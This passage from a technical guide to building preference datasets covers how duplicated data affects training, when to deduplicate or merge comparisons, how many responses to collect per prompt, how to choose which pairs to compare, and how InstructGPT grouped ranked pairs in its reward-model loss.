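An ordinary average shows this effect in its simplest form. Take $n$ examples that appear once and $d$ examples that appear $r$ times each. If the distinct examples are independent and equally noisy, their average is as precise as one from

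$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(n + rd)^2}{n + r^2 d}$$

independent examples. This is the effective sample size from the first section, with a correlation of 1 between copies. Let a dataset have 1,000 rows, of which 900 appear once. If the other 100 rows are also distinct, the effective size is 1,000. If they consist of ten examples repeated ten times, it falls to 526, and if they are all copies of one example, to 92.

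Repetition harms a simple average more when it is concentrated on fewer examples. A regression or language model with many parameters, however, can memorize a very small pool of repeated examples with little effect on its other predictions. The most harmful pool is therefore repeated often enough to influence the model but too large to memorize without noticeably affecting those predictions.

For a model with $N$ parameters, Chudnovsky and colleagues estimate the worst number of repeats as $2.31 \times 10^{10} \times N^{-0.96}$. For 7 billion parameters, the formula gives about eight repeats, but this is a weak basis for a rule because such a model is twenty times larger than any they trained. At around 60 billion parameters the formula gives one, which means no repetition, so it must fail at some smaller size.

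### What a repeated token is worth

How much repetition hurts also depends on what else the developer could have done. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) distinguish between how much worse repeated text is than new text, which matters to a developer with plenty of text, and whether another pass is better than stopping, which matters to a developer who has run out.

For the second question, they measured the value of a repeated token as a fraction of a new one's. If two passes over 1 billion tokens produce the same loss as one pass over 1.9 billion, each repeated token is worth 0.9 of a new token. Their main experiment trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for 1 to 16 passes over web text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. With up to 20 training tokens per parameter, the average value of repeated tokens fell to half after about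 four to five passes. With 300 tokens per parameter, this took about ten passes.

Compared with new text at equal compute, repetition raised the loss by approximately

$$\Delta L = 0.0203\, z^{1.07}, \qquad z = \frac{(R-1)N}{U}$$

bits per byte of text, where $R$ is the number of passes, $N$ the number of parameters and $U$ the number of distinct tokens. The quantity $z$ is the number of extra passes divided by the distinct tokens available per parameter.

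When Chai and Xiong trained every model on the same 1 billion tokens, a model with 127 million parameters reached its lowest loss after about 15 passes, and one with 2 billion after about four. When they increased the amount of text in proportion to model size, the best number of passes over web text stayed near four. This difference helps explain why earlier studies disagreed on whether larger models tolerate less repetition.

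They also tested whether the distribution of repeats matters. One set of runs took half its training tokens from text seen twice, and another took a third from text seen four times. Both had the same number of distinct tokens and the same number of repeat exposures. Concentrating the repeats in less text raised the loss by only 0.004 bits per byte. Training on each chunk of data several times in a row, instead of returning to it on the next pass, raised the loss by as much as 0.46.

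Moderate repetition of part of the data also did little harm. Drawing half the training tokens from text seen twice raised the loss by at most 0.004 bits per byte at any model size tested. With text seen eight times, the increase was 0.032 for a model with 45 million parameters and 0.022 for one with 1.2 billion. In Chudnovsky and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, larger models lost a greater share of their compute. Both results can be right, because Chudnovsky and colleagues looked at the worst case for each model, with hundreds or thousands of repeats, and converted the increase in loss into compute.

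### Whether rewordings act like copies

The experiments above repeated exact text. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, asked whether texts with the same meaning also act as duplicates. They compared gradients, which describe how training on a text would change each of a model's parameters. If two texts have similar gradients, training on the second mostly repeats what the model learned from the first.

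One experiment compared the gradients that language models produced for 1,000 web texts and six altered versions of each. Three versions were translations into Chinese, French and German. The other three had random character changes, missing words or every other letter capitalized. In weaker models, several kinds of altered text had gradients no more similar to the original's than those of unrelated English texts. Language and capitalization affected these models' gradients more than meaning did. In stronger models, the altered versions' gradients were consistently closer to the original's than those of unrelated texts.

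Kazdan and colleagues turn this into an effective sample size. For $n$ examples drawn at random from $K$ equally common meanings,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + \rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the variation in gradients that texts with the same meaning have in common. With 10,000 examples and 2,500 meanings, a weak model with $\rho = 0.1$ would learn as much as from about 7,140 independent examples. For a stronger model with $\rho = 0.5$, the figure would be about 3,330. The values of $\rho$ here are illustrations, but they show how the same dataset can be more redundant for a better model.

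The evidence that this redundancy does harm is indirect. Kazdan and colleagues couldn't afford to train models large enough to recognise rewordings well, so they used exact copies in place of rewordings in their training runs. When they drew the training text from a limited pool of documents, the loss rose more for larger models, up to 344 million parameters. They also didn't test ordinary paraphrases, such as two people's versions of the same question, which are the rewordings most likely to appear among prompts.

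### When repetition helps

Charton and Kempe (2024), in *Emergent Properties with Repeated Examples*, found that training on repeated examples can work better than training on new ones, even when the supply of new ones is unlimited. They trained models with 35 million parameters on program-generated examples to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to a million. Each model had a budget of about 1 billion training examples. The score is the number of divisors from 1 to 100 that a model learned to predict, averaged over five models.

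| Distinct examples | Average times seen | Divisors learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | About 1,000 | 21 |
| 25 million | 42 | 62 |
| 50 million | About 20 | 60 |
| 100 million | About 10 | 37 |
| New examples throughout | 1 | 27 |

Repeating a few examples many times also helped, provided they were mixed with many others. Charton and Kempe drew a quarter of the training data from 50,000 randomly chosen examples, so the model saw each of them about 3,000 times. The rest came from a larger set, whose examples it saw only a few times each. These models learned 69 divisors with a smaller training budget of 600 million examples, counting repeats. Choosing the repeated examples for their content instead of at random improved the results little or not at all.

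Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a similar benefit in a setting closer to preference training. They fine-tuned existing language models on worked solutions with long chains of reasoning. Every run in their main comparison had 51,200 training steps of one example each. They tested the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo3-7B on two mathematics competitions and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It averaged 17% after one pass over 51,200 examples and 39% after 32 passes over 1,600 examples.

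Loss on unseen solutions rose during the repeated training, which is usually a sign of overfitting, but accuracy on the tests improved. Accuracy stopped improving once the model could predict nearly every token of its training solutions, and further passes sometimes lowered it. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, peaked at 29% after eight passes and fell to 12% after 128.

Much of the improvement came from learning to finish. Models trained for one pass often kept reasoning until they hit the length limit and so never gave an answer. Kopiczko and colleagues report the details for GPQA:

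| Passes | Distinct examples | Answers finished | Correct, of all | Correct, of finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 31% | 13% | 43% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 62% | 28% | 46% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 99% | 40% | 41% |

Accuracy among finished answers barely changed, so the higher completion rate can account for the whole gain. The model's reasoning may still have improved, because the model trained for one pass may have finished mainly the easier questions. In that case, 41% accuracy on nearly all the questions is a better performance than 43% on a third of them.

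Another of their experiments also suggests that the model learned the form of a solution more than its content. They trained Olmo3-7B only on solutions that ended in a wrong answer. After 16 passes, it scored 29% on GPQA, against 23% for a model trained on correct solutions. The two models scored similarly on the mathematics tests.

### Why the results differ

Repeating a few rows heavily may do harm, while repeating the whole dataset evenly is safe. That would fit both Chudnovsky and colleagues' losses and Kopiczko and colleagues' gains, which came from even repetition. But Charton and Kempe got their best results by showing a model 50,000 examples thousands of times each, so concentrated repetition can help on some tasks, for reasons that aren't known.

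The different measures of success explain more of the difference in results. Chudnovsky and colleagues, like Chai and Xiong, measured how well a model predicts held-out text of the same kind as its training data. Kopiczko and colleagues measured correct answers, and their results would have looked like a failure if they had reported only loss. Repetition may therefore help a developer who wants a model to finish its answers, even if it makes the model worse at predicting other people's solutions.

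The effect of repetition also depends on the model's starting point. The pretraining experiments began with untrained models, which had to learn everything from the text they were given. Chai and Xiong's formula gives an absurd result for the fine-tuning experiment. The 1,600 solutions had at most 16 million tokens in total, so with 7 billion parameters and 31 extra passes, $z$ is over 13,000 and the predicted increase in loss is more than 500 bits per byte. Guessing each byte at random gives a loss of only eight bits per byte. Their formula was never meant for fine-tuning, and neither was any safe number of repeats taken from pretraining.

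### What carries over to preference data

None of these six studies used comparisons as training data, so we can only infer how their results apply to preference data. The mechanism carries over only partly.

A row duplicated by an export error has much the same effect in both settings, because the copy adds weight without adding evidence. In the wine example, Ana preferred A and Ben preferred B, so the best-fitting gap between the two scores was zero. If Ana's row appears twice, the gap becomes $\log 2$, or 0.69, and the reward model predicts that 67% of raters prefer A. If it appears nine times, the prediction is 90%.

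Raters' choices are noisier than the answers in Charton and Kempe's experiment, where every greatest common divisor given was correct. Raters sometimes change their minds about a pair, so a duplicated row may give extra weight to a choice the rater would not make again.

The likely harm depends on how many times each comparison is repeated. Chai and Xiong found almost no harm when a model saw half its training text twice, so occasional duplicate rows probably matter little. One comparison copied hundreds of times is a more serious risk. Deleting the copies is worthwhile in either case because it loses no information.

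**The same prompt with new responses.** In pretraining, a repeated passage makes the model predict the same tokens again. A reward model doesn't predict the prompt at all. It learns from the difference between two responses' scores. Write $p$ for the probability it gives to A beating B, and $g$ for the gradient of A's score minus the gradient of B's. The gradients of the loss for the two possible verdicts are then

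$$\nabla L_{A \succ B} = -(1-p)\,g, \qquad \nabla L_{B \succ A} = p\,g$$

Whatever the prompt contributes equally to both scores cancels out in $g$. A comparison of two new responses to the same prompt has a different $g$, so it isn't a copy of the earlier comparison. The two may still overlap, for example if both compare a long answer with a short one.

When Ben judges a pair that Ana has already judged and disagrees with her, the formulas show that his row pushes the scores in exactly the opposite direction to hers. If he agrees, his row has the same effect on training as a copy of hers, but it should stay because the extra weight reflects a second person's choice of A.

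Kazdan and colleagues' results suggest that a strong reward model will treat two wordings of a question as nearly the same. Comparisons that use the two wordings are redundant only if their responses and verdicts also match. Rewording is a bigger concern when a program generates the prompts. Kazdan and colleagues found that similar documents accumulate faster in a synthetic collection than in ordinary web text, and the same may be true of synthetic prompts.

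The case against repetition in pretraining depends on the developer being able to replace a repeated document with a new one, but deleting a comparison from a preference dataset doesn't supply another. In the first section's example, 10,000 comparisons on 2,500 prompts were worth about 5,260 independent ones. Keeping one per prompt would leave only 2,500 and lose more than half the information. The calculation is different before labelling starts, because the same money could pay for comparisons on new prompts.

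Lee and colleagues' strongest argument for deduplication is that the model then copies less of its training data. This doesn't apply to a reward model, which produces a score and not text, but it may apply to DPO, which trains the language model itself. A model trained with DPO could repeat a response word for word if that response wins in many duplicate rows, so the builder should check such responses for personal information.

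Kopiczko and colleagues' result gives little reason to repeat comparisons on purpose. Their models benefited from practice at a format, even when the final answers were wrong. But builders of preference datasets collect comparisons for their verdicts, and reversing every verdict would train the reward model to prefer the worse response. A later section covers whether several passes over correct verdicts help.

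### What to delete, merge or keep

The following rule is an inference from these arguments, and none of the six studies tested it.

| Rows have in common | What to do |
|---|---|
| Prompt, both responses, verdict, rater and timestamp | Delete all but one |
| The same original judgment, under two source names | Delete all but one |
| Prompt and both responses, but different raters or dates | Keep, or merge into one row that records every vote |
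| Prompt only, or prompt and one response | Keep |
| Meaning of the prompt, with new responses | Keep, and give the prompts a shared cluster label |
| Meaning of the prompt, with the same two responses, rater and timestamp | Read a sample, and delete if a program produced the rewording |

Merging duplicate comparisons is safe only if the merged row keeps the vote counts. Twenty votes for A and five for B can become one row with a count of 20 to 5, and a training loss weighted by those counts can give exactly the same result as the 25 separate rows. If the merged row records only that A won, the dataset loses the five votes for B and the weight of the twenty for A.

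Some public datasets have no rater identifiers or timestamps, so identical rows could be copies or independent votes. The collection method may show which they are. If each pair went to a single rater once, identical rows are almost certainly errors and the builder can delete the extras. If each pair went to five raters, up to five identical rows are plausible, but more than five are not. Where the documentation doesn't give the number of raters, the builder can train one reward model with the repeated rows and another without them, then compare their accuracy on a test set split by prompt. If it is about the same, keeping the rows avoids throwing away real votes.

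## How many responses to collect per prompt and which pairs to compare

Before labelling starts, a builder can choose whether to spend a fixed budget on one comparison for each of many prompts or several comparisons for each of a few. If a prompt has more than two responses, the builder must also decide which pairs the raters will see. Studies of these choices are hard to compare because they count labels differently. A label can mean one judgment of one pair, one response placed in a ranking, or one training pair that took fifteen judgments to find.

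### How much information a ranking contains

A rater who ranks nine responses supplies 36 pairs for the training set (9 × 8 / 2). These pairs aren't independent, because if A ranks above B and B above C, A must also rank above C. Thirty-six independent yes-or-no answers could come out in about 69 billion ways, but nine responses have only 9!, or 362,880, possible orders. A choice among $n$ equally likely outcomes carries $\log_2 n$ bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

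| Responses in the ranking | Pairs | Maximum information | Bits per pair | Judgments needed to sort them, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 bit | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.6 bits | 0.86 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.6 bits | 0.76 | 5 |
| 9 | 36 | 18.5 bits | 0.51 | 19 |

These are upper limits. A ranking carries less information if one response is obviously the best, because part of the order is then predictable. Long rankings can still be worth collecting, because a rater who ranks nine responses reads only 4.5 times as much text as one who compares two. Picking a favourite from nine is quicker than ranking them all and yields eight training pairs, but it carries at most 3.2 bits.

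Separate judgments of all 36 pairs among nine responses give more information than 36 pairs copied from one ranking, because each judgment has its own chance error and the errors partly cancel out. Under the Bradley-Terry model, nine responses have only eight independent score gaps, and all 36 judgments help to estimate them. If the responses are about equally good, the estimated gap between two of them has a variance of 4 after one direct judgment, and of $8/k$ after one judgment of every pair among $k$ responses. For nine responses that is 0.89, as precise as 4.5 direct judgments of the same pair. The extra judgments therefore make the estimates more precise, but they are all about one prompt.

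### More responses or more prompts in training

Developers have collected different numbers of responses per prompt. For Llama 2, Meta collected two responses per prompt to cover as many prompts as possible, as Song, Yu and colleagues note in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment* (2024). The reward model in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) learned from 150,000 manually labelled examples, each with three ranked responses to one prompt.

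Song and colleagues compared the two strategies directly. They started with HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of paired responses, and had two other language models write two more responses per prompt. A reward model ranked all the responses. In the larger experiment, every training set contained 48,000 ranked responses, spread over 24,000, 16,000 or 12,000 prompts. One training method used the whole ranking and the other imitated only the top response. The table gives the average score that a second reward model assigned to the trained models' answers.

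| Model and training method | 24,000 prompts, 2 responses | 16,000 prompts, 3 responses | 12,000 prompts, 4 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, whole ranking | 53.8 | 54.7 | 55.3 |
| OPT-1.3B, top response only | 52.6 | 54.2 | 55.1 |
| LLaMA-7B, whole ranking | 55.2 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, top response only | 54.6 | 55.5 | 56.1 |

Four responses also beat two in all four rows when the budget was only 6,000 ranked responses, although three were no better than two for LLaMA-7B. When GPT-4 compared the LLaMA-7B models' answers, it also preferred those from models trained on longer rankings. Song and colleagues used three random seeds for OPT-1.3B but only one for LLaMA-7B, and didn't test more than four responses per prompt.

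The 12,000 rankings of four and the 24,000 rankings of two cover the same number of responses, but the rankings of four contain 72,000 pairs, three times as many. The smaller experiment is a fairer check because its four-response set has fewer pairs than the set it is compared with. Models trained on its 3,000 prompts with four responses each, or 18,000 pairs, scored 0.2 to 1.5 points higher than models trained on 24,000 prompts with one pair each. So the advantage doesn't come only from having more pairs.

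Much of the gain from longer rankings probably comes from better examples to imitate. The method that used only the top response gained about as much from them as the method that used the full ranking. The best of four responses is usually better than the best of two, which helps a language model that copies it. A reward model doesn't copy responses, so it may gain less. The rankings in this experiment also came from a reward model, which is more consistent than people are, and OpenAssistant built both that model and the one that scored the results. The experiment is good evidence for ranking four responses when a reward model does the ranking, but weaker evidence for paying people to do it.

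The number of prompts is also an imperfect measure of breadth, because new prompts can resemble old ones. Song and colleagues compared adding 6,000 random prompts with adding 6,000 chosen for low word overlap with the existing ones. Scores with the chosen prompts differed from those with random prompts by −0.4 to +0.9 points and were higher in five of six comparisons. Choosing varied prompts may help a little, but the gains are close to the noise.

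*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026), a study of search models, found the opposite of Song and colleagues' main result. Its training data consisted of queries and passages that a language model had marked as relevant. With the total number of marked passages fixed, one passage for every query gave better results at the top of the search list than four passages for a quarter of the queries. This is weak evidence about preference data, because marking a passage as relevant is a different task from comparing two responses, but it shows that more labels per item isn't always better.

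### More responses or more prompts in testing

A test set, by contrast, is meant to show how good a model is or which of several models is best. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) asked how well a reward model's test accuracy predicts the quality of a language model optimised with it. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and used each in turn as the true standard for the other nine. They then optimised a language model in two ways. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. PPO, a reinforcement learning method, changes the language model itself.

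Wen and colleagues found that more responses per prompt generally gave better predictions when the total number of responses in the test set was fixed. They also fixed the number of comparisons, using simulated raters who made errors according to the Bradley-Terry model. In that setting, more responses per prompt still improved predictions of best-of-N results, but the benefit shrank quickly with each additional response. Predictions of PPO results did not improve significantly.

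The choice of responses can matter more than their number. Going from two responses per prompt to five raised the rank correlation between test accuracy and best-of-N results from 0.635 to 0.656, a gain within the reported uncertainty of about 0.04. The original response pairs in the RewardBench benchmark, which came from many models, gave a correlation of 0.753. Pairs of a middling and a poor response predicted best-of-N results best, while pairs of an excellent and a middling response worked better for PPO. Builders who plan to use reinforcement learning should therefore include some pairs of good answers that are close in quality in the test set.

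If the aim is to estimate a model's average score, breadth is clearly better. Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models by searching over a handful of parameters and scoring each candidate by the share of maths problems it solved. To decide how many answers to sample per problem, they measured the correlation $\rho$ between answers to the same prompt. By the effective sample size formula from the first section, four answers to one prompt are worth $4/(1+3\rho)$ independent ones. These are four of the ten models they measured:

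| Model | Success rate | Correlation | Independent answers that four are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 1% | 0.03 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43% | 0.10 | 3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 0.35 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66% | 0.67 | 1.3 |

Two models with almost the same success rate had very different correlations, so a dataset builder can't reuse a correlation measured in another project. These correlations also don't apply to comparisons, because an easy prompt's effect on both responses cancels out.

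High correlation between answers can also make them harder to rank. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 73% of the groups of four answers were all right or all wrong, compared with the 20% expected if the answers were independent. A rater who judged only correctness would have no reason to prefer one answer over another in those groups. Sampling more responses from the same model may therefore produce many near-ties, and adding responses from other models is one way to avoid them.

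### All pairs, random pairs and the best against the rest

The simplest plan is to compare every pair, which takes 6 judgments for four responses, 28 for eight and 120 for sixteen. Comparing only a random subset of pairs takes fewer judgments but can leave some responses unconnected to the others. If a builder randomly picks three of the six pairs among four responses, there is a one-in-five chance that the pairs form a triangle and leave out the fourth response. Comparing the responses in a chain (A with B, B with C and C with D) also takes three judgments and always connects all four.

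Another common plan is to find the best of $N$ responses and pair it with one other, either a random one or the worst, so that each prompt provides a single training pair. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, show that a larger $N$ has two opposing effects on a reward model trained on such pairs.

A larger $N$ widens the score gaps that the reward model learns. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the language model's responses that are no better than $y$. In a simplified version, where the rejected response is a fresh random draw and any particular response is rare, the gap between responses $y$ and $y'$ is approximately

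$$(N-1)\,\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}$$

For responses at the 90th and 60th percentiles, the gap is 0.41 with $N=2$ and 6.1 with $N=16$. With a wider gap, it takes larger estimation errors for the reward model to put the two responses in the wrong order. But with a larger $N$, nearly every chosen response is excellent, so the data contain few comparisons between middling responses. Pukdee and colleagues call this a loss of connectivity.

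They tested the trade-off with responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, treating an existing reward model's judgments as error-free. Training on 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ responses per prompt gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$, but required 32,768 responses instead of 16,384. They therefore recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce and a small one when generating responses is the bottleneck. As the number of pairs grew, a small $N$ eventually gave higher accuracy than a large one in simulated data, but only matched the accuracy of a large one with real text.

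This advice depends on how much work each label takes. Pukdee and colleagues say that finding the best of $N$ responses takes $\log_2 N$ comparisons, which is four for sixteen responses. But four is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes fifteen comparisons because every response except the winner must lose once. If raters judge one pair at a time, the 2,048 pairs take 30,720 judgments, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 ordinary comparisons. A large $N$ saves labour only if a rater can pick the best of sixteen at a glance, which may be possible with images but not with long answers. A builder who runs a knockout should keep all fifteen judgments, because each is a valid comparison.

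The quality of the generated responses also matters. In an experiment with $N=4$, Pukdee and colleagues changed how often responses of different quality appeared. On a safety dataset, more low-scoring responses improved the reward model's accuracy and more high-scoring ones lowered it substantially. They attribute this to the reward model learning a larger gap between two responses when a larger share of responses falls between them in quality. For safety, it therefore helps to have many mediocre responses between the harmful and the acceptable ones.

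A larger $N$ can also make results worse when the pairs train a language model directly. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train four models on the responses that a reward model scored best and worst out of up to 200 per prompt. As the number of responses rose from 5 to 200, the models' results fluctuated or eventually declined.

The problem seems to be the choice of rejected response. Xiao and colleagues picked seven responses per prompt at set points in the score distribution and trained on each of the 21 possible pairings. The best results came from rejecting a response about two standard deviations below the average score rather than the lowest-scoring one. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pairing that response with one two standard deviations above the average gave a win rate of 48.2%, about three points higher than pairing the best response with the worst.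 Pairing two good responses, one and two standard deviations above the average, gave only 34.6%. A simple version of their method uses the worst of five random responses as the rejected response and the best of all available responses as the chosen one.

### Tournament schedules

A tournament uses earlier results to choose later pairs. In each round of a Swiss tournament, responses with similar running scores are paired, so raters spend little time on one-sided comparisons. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated this for 100 items with known values. Comparing all 4,950 pairs gave estimates that correlated at about 0.96 with the true values. Their best method, a Swiss tournament that chooses the pairs with the least predictable outcomes, did better with about 550 comparisons, and it also did better than the same number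 of random pairs.

The size of the saving is uncertain, because in a second experiment the same method used up to 2,500 comparisons. The saving also depends on having many items. Four responses make only six pairs, so even a perfect schedule could save just a few judgments. Each round has to wait for the previous round's results, which is a problem when a vendor delivers labels in weekly batches. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos ranked items but didn't train a language model on the comparisons, so their result doesn't show how well a reward model would judge new text.

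### Choosing pairs for what they teach

A reward model scores responses by their features, so a comparison on one prompt can also teach it about others. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use this to choose pairs. Let $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ be the lists of features that the reward model computes for two responses, and let $p$ be the probability that a rater prefers the first. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, the comparison contributes

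$$p(1-p)\,(\phi_1-\phi_2)(\phi_1-\phi_2)^\top$$

to the Fisher information, a matrix that measures how precisely the data determine the weights. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even contest, 0.10 when 88% of raters would agree, and 0.01 when 99% would. The rest of the expression grows as the responses become more different.

A comparison is more informative when its outcome is uncertain and when the two responses differ more, but these two factors conflict. Two nearly identical responses make the outcome uncertain but have hardly any difference to learn from, while a brilliant answer paired with nonsense has an obvious outcome. With a single feature, a comparison is most informative at a score gap of 2.4, where about 92% of raters prefer the better response. If each response had its own separate score instead, evenly matched pairs would be the most informative. Always choosing the most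 evenly matched pairs is therefore not the best rule for a reward model that learns from features.

The matrix also shows when comparisons in a batch are redundant. Suppose a reward model uses two features, length and politeness. If every pair differs only in length, the determinant of the summed matrix is zero, because the data contain no information about the weight for politeness. Adding a pair that differs in politeness makes the determinant positive. Shen and colleagues select the batch with the largest determinant, which is called D-optimal design. They compared eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. D-optimal design and a variant that accounts for earlier labels performed best and most consistently.

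They also found that comparisons between responses to different prompts, which ordinary preference data don't include, made more efficient use of labels. These comparisons may be hard for raters, who might have to judge, for example, whether a recipe is better than a proof.

### A criterion for the final model

Shen and colleagues choose pairs to improve the reward model. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose them to improve the language model that results from DPO. They measure the quality of a language model $\pi$ by

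$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $r^*$ is the true but unknown score that reflects people's preferences, and the second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The goal is to choose pairs so that the model trained on $n$ comparisons, $\hat\pi_n$, comes as close as possible to the best achievable model, $\pi^*$.

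Their main result bounds the shortfall. For large enough $n$ and with high probability,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi_n) \le \frac{C}{n}\,\operatorname{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\big)$$

The matrix $I$ measures how strongly each direction of change in the model's parameters affects its responses. The matrix $\Sigma_D$ measures how much information the selected comparisons provide about each direction, and $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the selection. Han and colleagues also prove a lower bound that contains the same trace. No training method using the same pairs can do better than this bound when results are averaged over possible true parameters, so the trace is a sound criterion for choosing pairs.

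Suppose, for example, that there are two directions, with importance 4 and 1, and each comparison is informative about one of them. If a share $a$ of the labels goes to the more important direction, the trace is $4/a + 1/(1-a)$. An even split gives 10, while putting two thirds of the labels on the more important direction gives the minimum, 9, so the builder needs 10% fewer labels for the same bound. If the importances are 100 and 1, the saving rises to 40%. Selection therefore helps most when a few directions matter far more than the rest.

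The true parameters are unknown before training, so Han and colleagues use those of the reference model instead. They prove that this is nearly optimal if the reference model is close enough to the best model. The procedure then needs no labels in advance:

1. Generate more responses per prompt than raters will compare.
2. For every possible pair, use the reference model to calculate which parameter directions the comparison would inform.
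3. Find the sampling probabilities for the pairs that minimise the trace.
4. Draw the pairs with these probabilities and send them to raters in a single batch.

In simulations that match the theory, pairs selected this way did almost as well as pairs selected with the true parameters, and better than random pairs. Favouring the reference model's most likely responses worked poorly. In one simulation with sixteen responses to each of 200 prompts, this method's shortfall was 4% to 44% smaller than that of Dope, an earlier selection method, and about 60% smaller than that of a one-batch version of ActiveDPO, another earlier method.

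The tests with language models are less extensive. One test trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier providing the true score. The dataset builder selected either 175 of 1,000 prompts with two responses each, or one of the 28 possible pairs among eight responses to each of 175 prompts. Both kinds of selection improved the balance between reward and distance from the reference model.

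The other test used 160,800 human comparisons from HH-RLHF and a model with 2.8 billion parameters. Training on the 50% or 60% of comparisons selected by the criterion gave higher win rates, as judged by GPT-4.1, than training on an arbitrary subset of the same size. But each prompt in that dataset already had a fixed pair of responses, so the test supports using the criterion to choose among existing comparisons. The only language-model evidence for using it to choose which responses to compare comes from the film reviews.

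### Dividing 12,000 labels

Suppose a project can collect 12,000 labels, each one rater's judgment of one pair. It could use a wide plan, with two responses to each of 12,000 prompts, or a deep plan, with four responses to each of 2,000 prompts and all six pairs compared.

| | Wide plan | Deep plan |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 12,000 | 2,000 |
| Responses to generate | 24,000 | 8,000 |
| Independent score gaps | 12,000 | 6,000 |
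| Variance of each estimated gap, for evenly matched responses | 4 | 2 |
| Effective sample size, if comparisons on a prompt have a correlation of 0.3 | 12,000 | 4,800 |
| Chance of missing a topic that comes up in one prompt in 1,000 | Below 0.001% | 14% |

The deep plan measures half as many score gaps, each with half the variance. This precision helps when ranking four particular responses, but training a reward model also averages out rater errors across prompts, so the measurements for each prompt don't have to be precise. The wide plan is the better default for training a reward model when prompts are easy to obtain. The correlation of 0.3 is again an illustration. At 0.1, the deep plan's effective sample size would be 8,000, and at zero the two plans would have the same effective sample size.

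The answer changes if prompts are expensive. Suppose a new prompt with its responses costs as much as $c$ judgments. With a within-prompt correlation of $r$, the number of comparisons per prompt that gives the largest effective sample size for the money is

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{c\,(1-r)}{r}}$$

or one, if the formula gives less than one. With $r=0.3$ and prompts that cost as much as three judgments, $m$ is 2.6, so two or three comparisons per prompt are best. Six would be worthwhile only if a prompt cost as much as about fifteen judgments. Prompts from a live product are often almost free, while experts may need an hour to write a difficult one, so a single dataset can reasonably use different numbers for different kinds of prompts. Asking more raters about the same pair is a separate use of the budget, which a later section covers.

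If generating responses costs little, the builder can also keep all 12,000 prompts, generate eight responses for each, and use Han and colleagues' criterion to choose one pair per prompt. This takes 96,000 responses but no additional labels. The evidence for selecting responses this way is limited, so a pilot is sensible. The builder could collect 1,000 labels on selected pairs and 1,000 on random pairs for the same prompts, train one model on each set, and compare the models on test prompts that appear in neither set.

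## Weighting prompts that have many comparisons

Turning rankings into pairs gives prompts with more responses a disproportionate share of the dataset. A prompt with nine responses has 4.5 times as many responses as a prompt with two, but 36 times as many pairs. Search engineers ran into this problem earlier. According to *Neural ranking models for document retrieval* (2021), a survey of search methods, training on pairs of documents magnifies any imbalance between queries, and one wrong relevance score mislabels several pairs. Similarly, a rater who accidentally ranks the best of nine responses last creates eight wrong comparisons.

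### How OpenAI trained the InstructGPT reward model

The usual remedy comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT. To collect comparisons faster, OpenAI had raters rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass.

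They attribute the overfitting to repetition within the pass. In a ranking of $K$ responses, each response belongs to $K-1$ pairs. Shuffling puts those pairs in different batches, so a response from a nine-way ranking can be used in eight separate updates. The reward model overfitted when they trained it for several passes, and eight updates on the same text have a similar effect.

Ouyang and colleagues therefore put all the pairs from one prompt into a single batch element. The model scores each response once, and all the comparisons on that prompt contribute to the same update. Written out for one prompt, the loss is

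$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(y_c,\, y_r)} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where the sum runs over all pairs in the ranking and $\binom{K}{2} = K(K-1)/2$ is their number. Each batch held 64 prompts and so up to 2,304 comparisons. The change also saves computation, because nine responses need nine runs through the model, while 36 separate pairs would need 72.

Ouyang and colleagues report that the reward model no longer overfitted with this method and that its accuracy and loss on validation data were much better, but they give no numbers. Lambert describes the method as common practice.

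The formula can underweight prompts whose rankings contain ties. OpenAI dropped tied pairs, so a ranking of four responses with one tie has five pairs left instead of six. If the code still divides their total loss by six, as the formula literally specifies, that prompt gets five sixths of the weight of a prompt without ties. Dividing by the number of remaining pairs avoids this.

### Grouping and averaging

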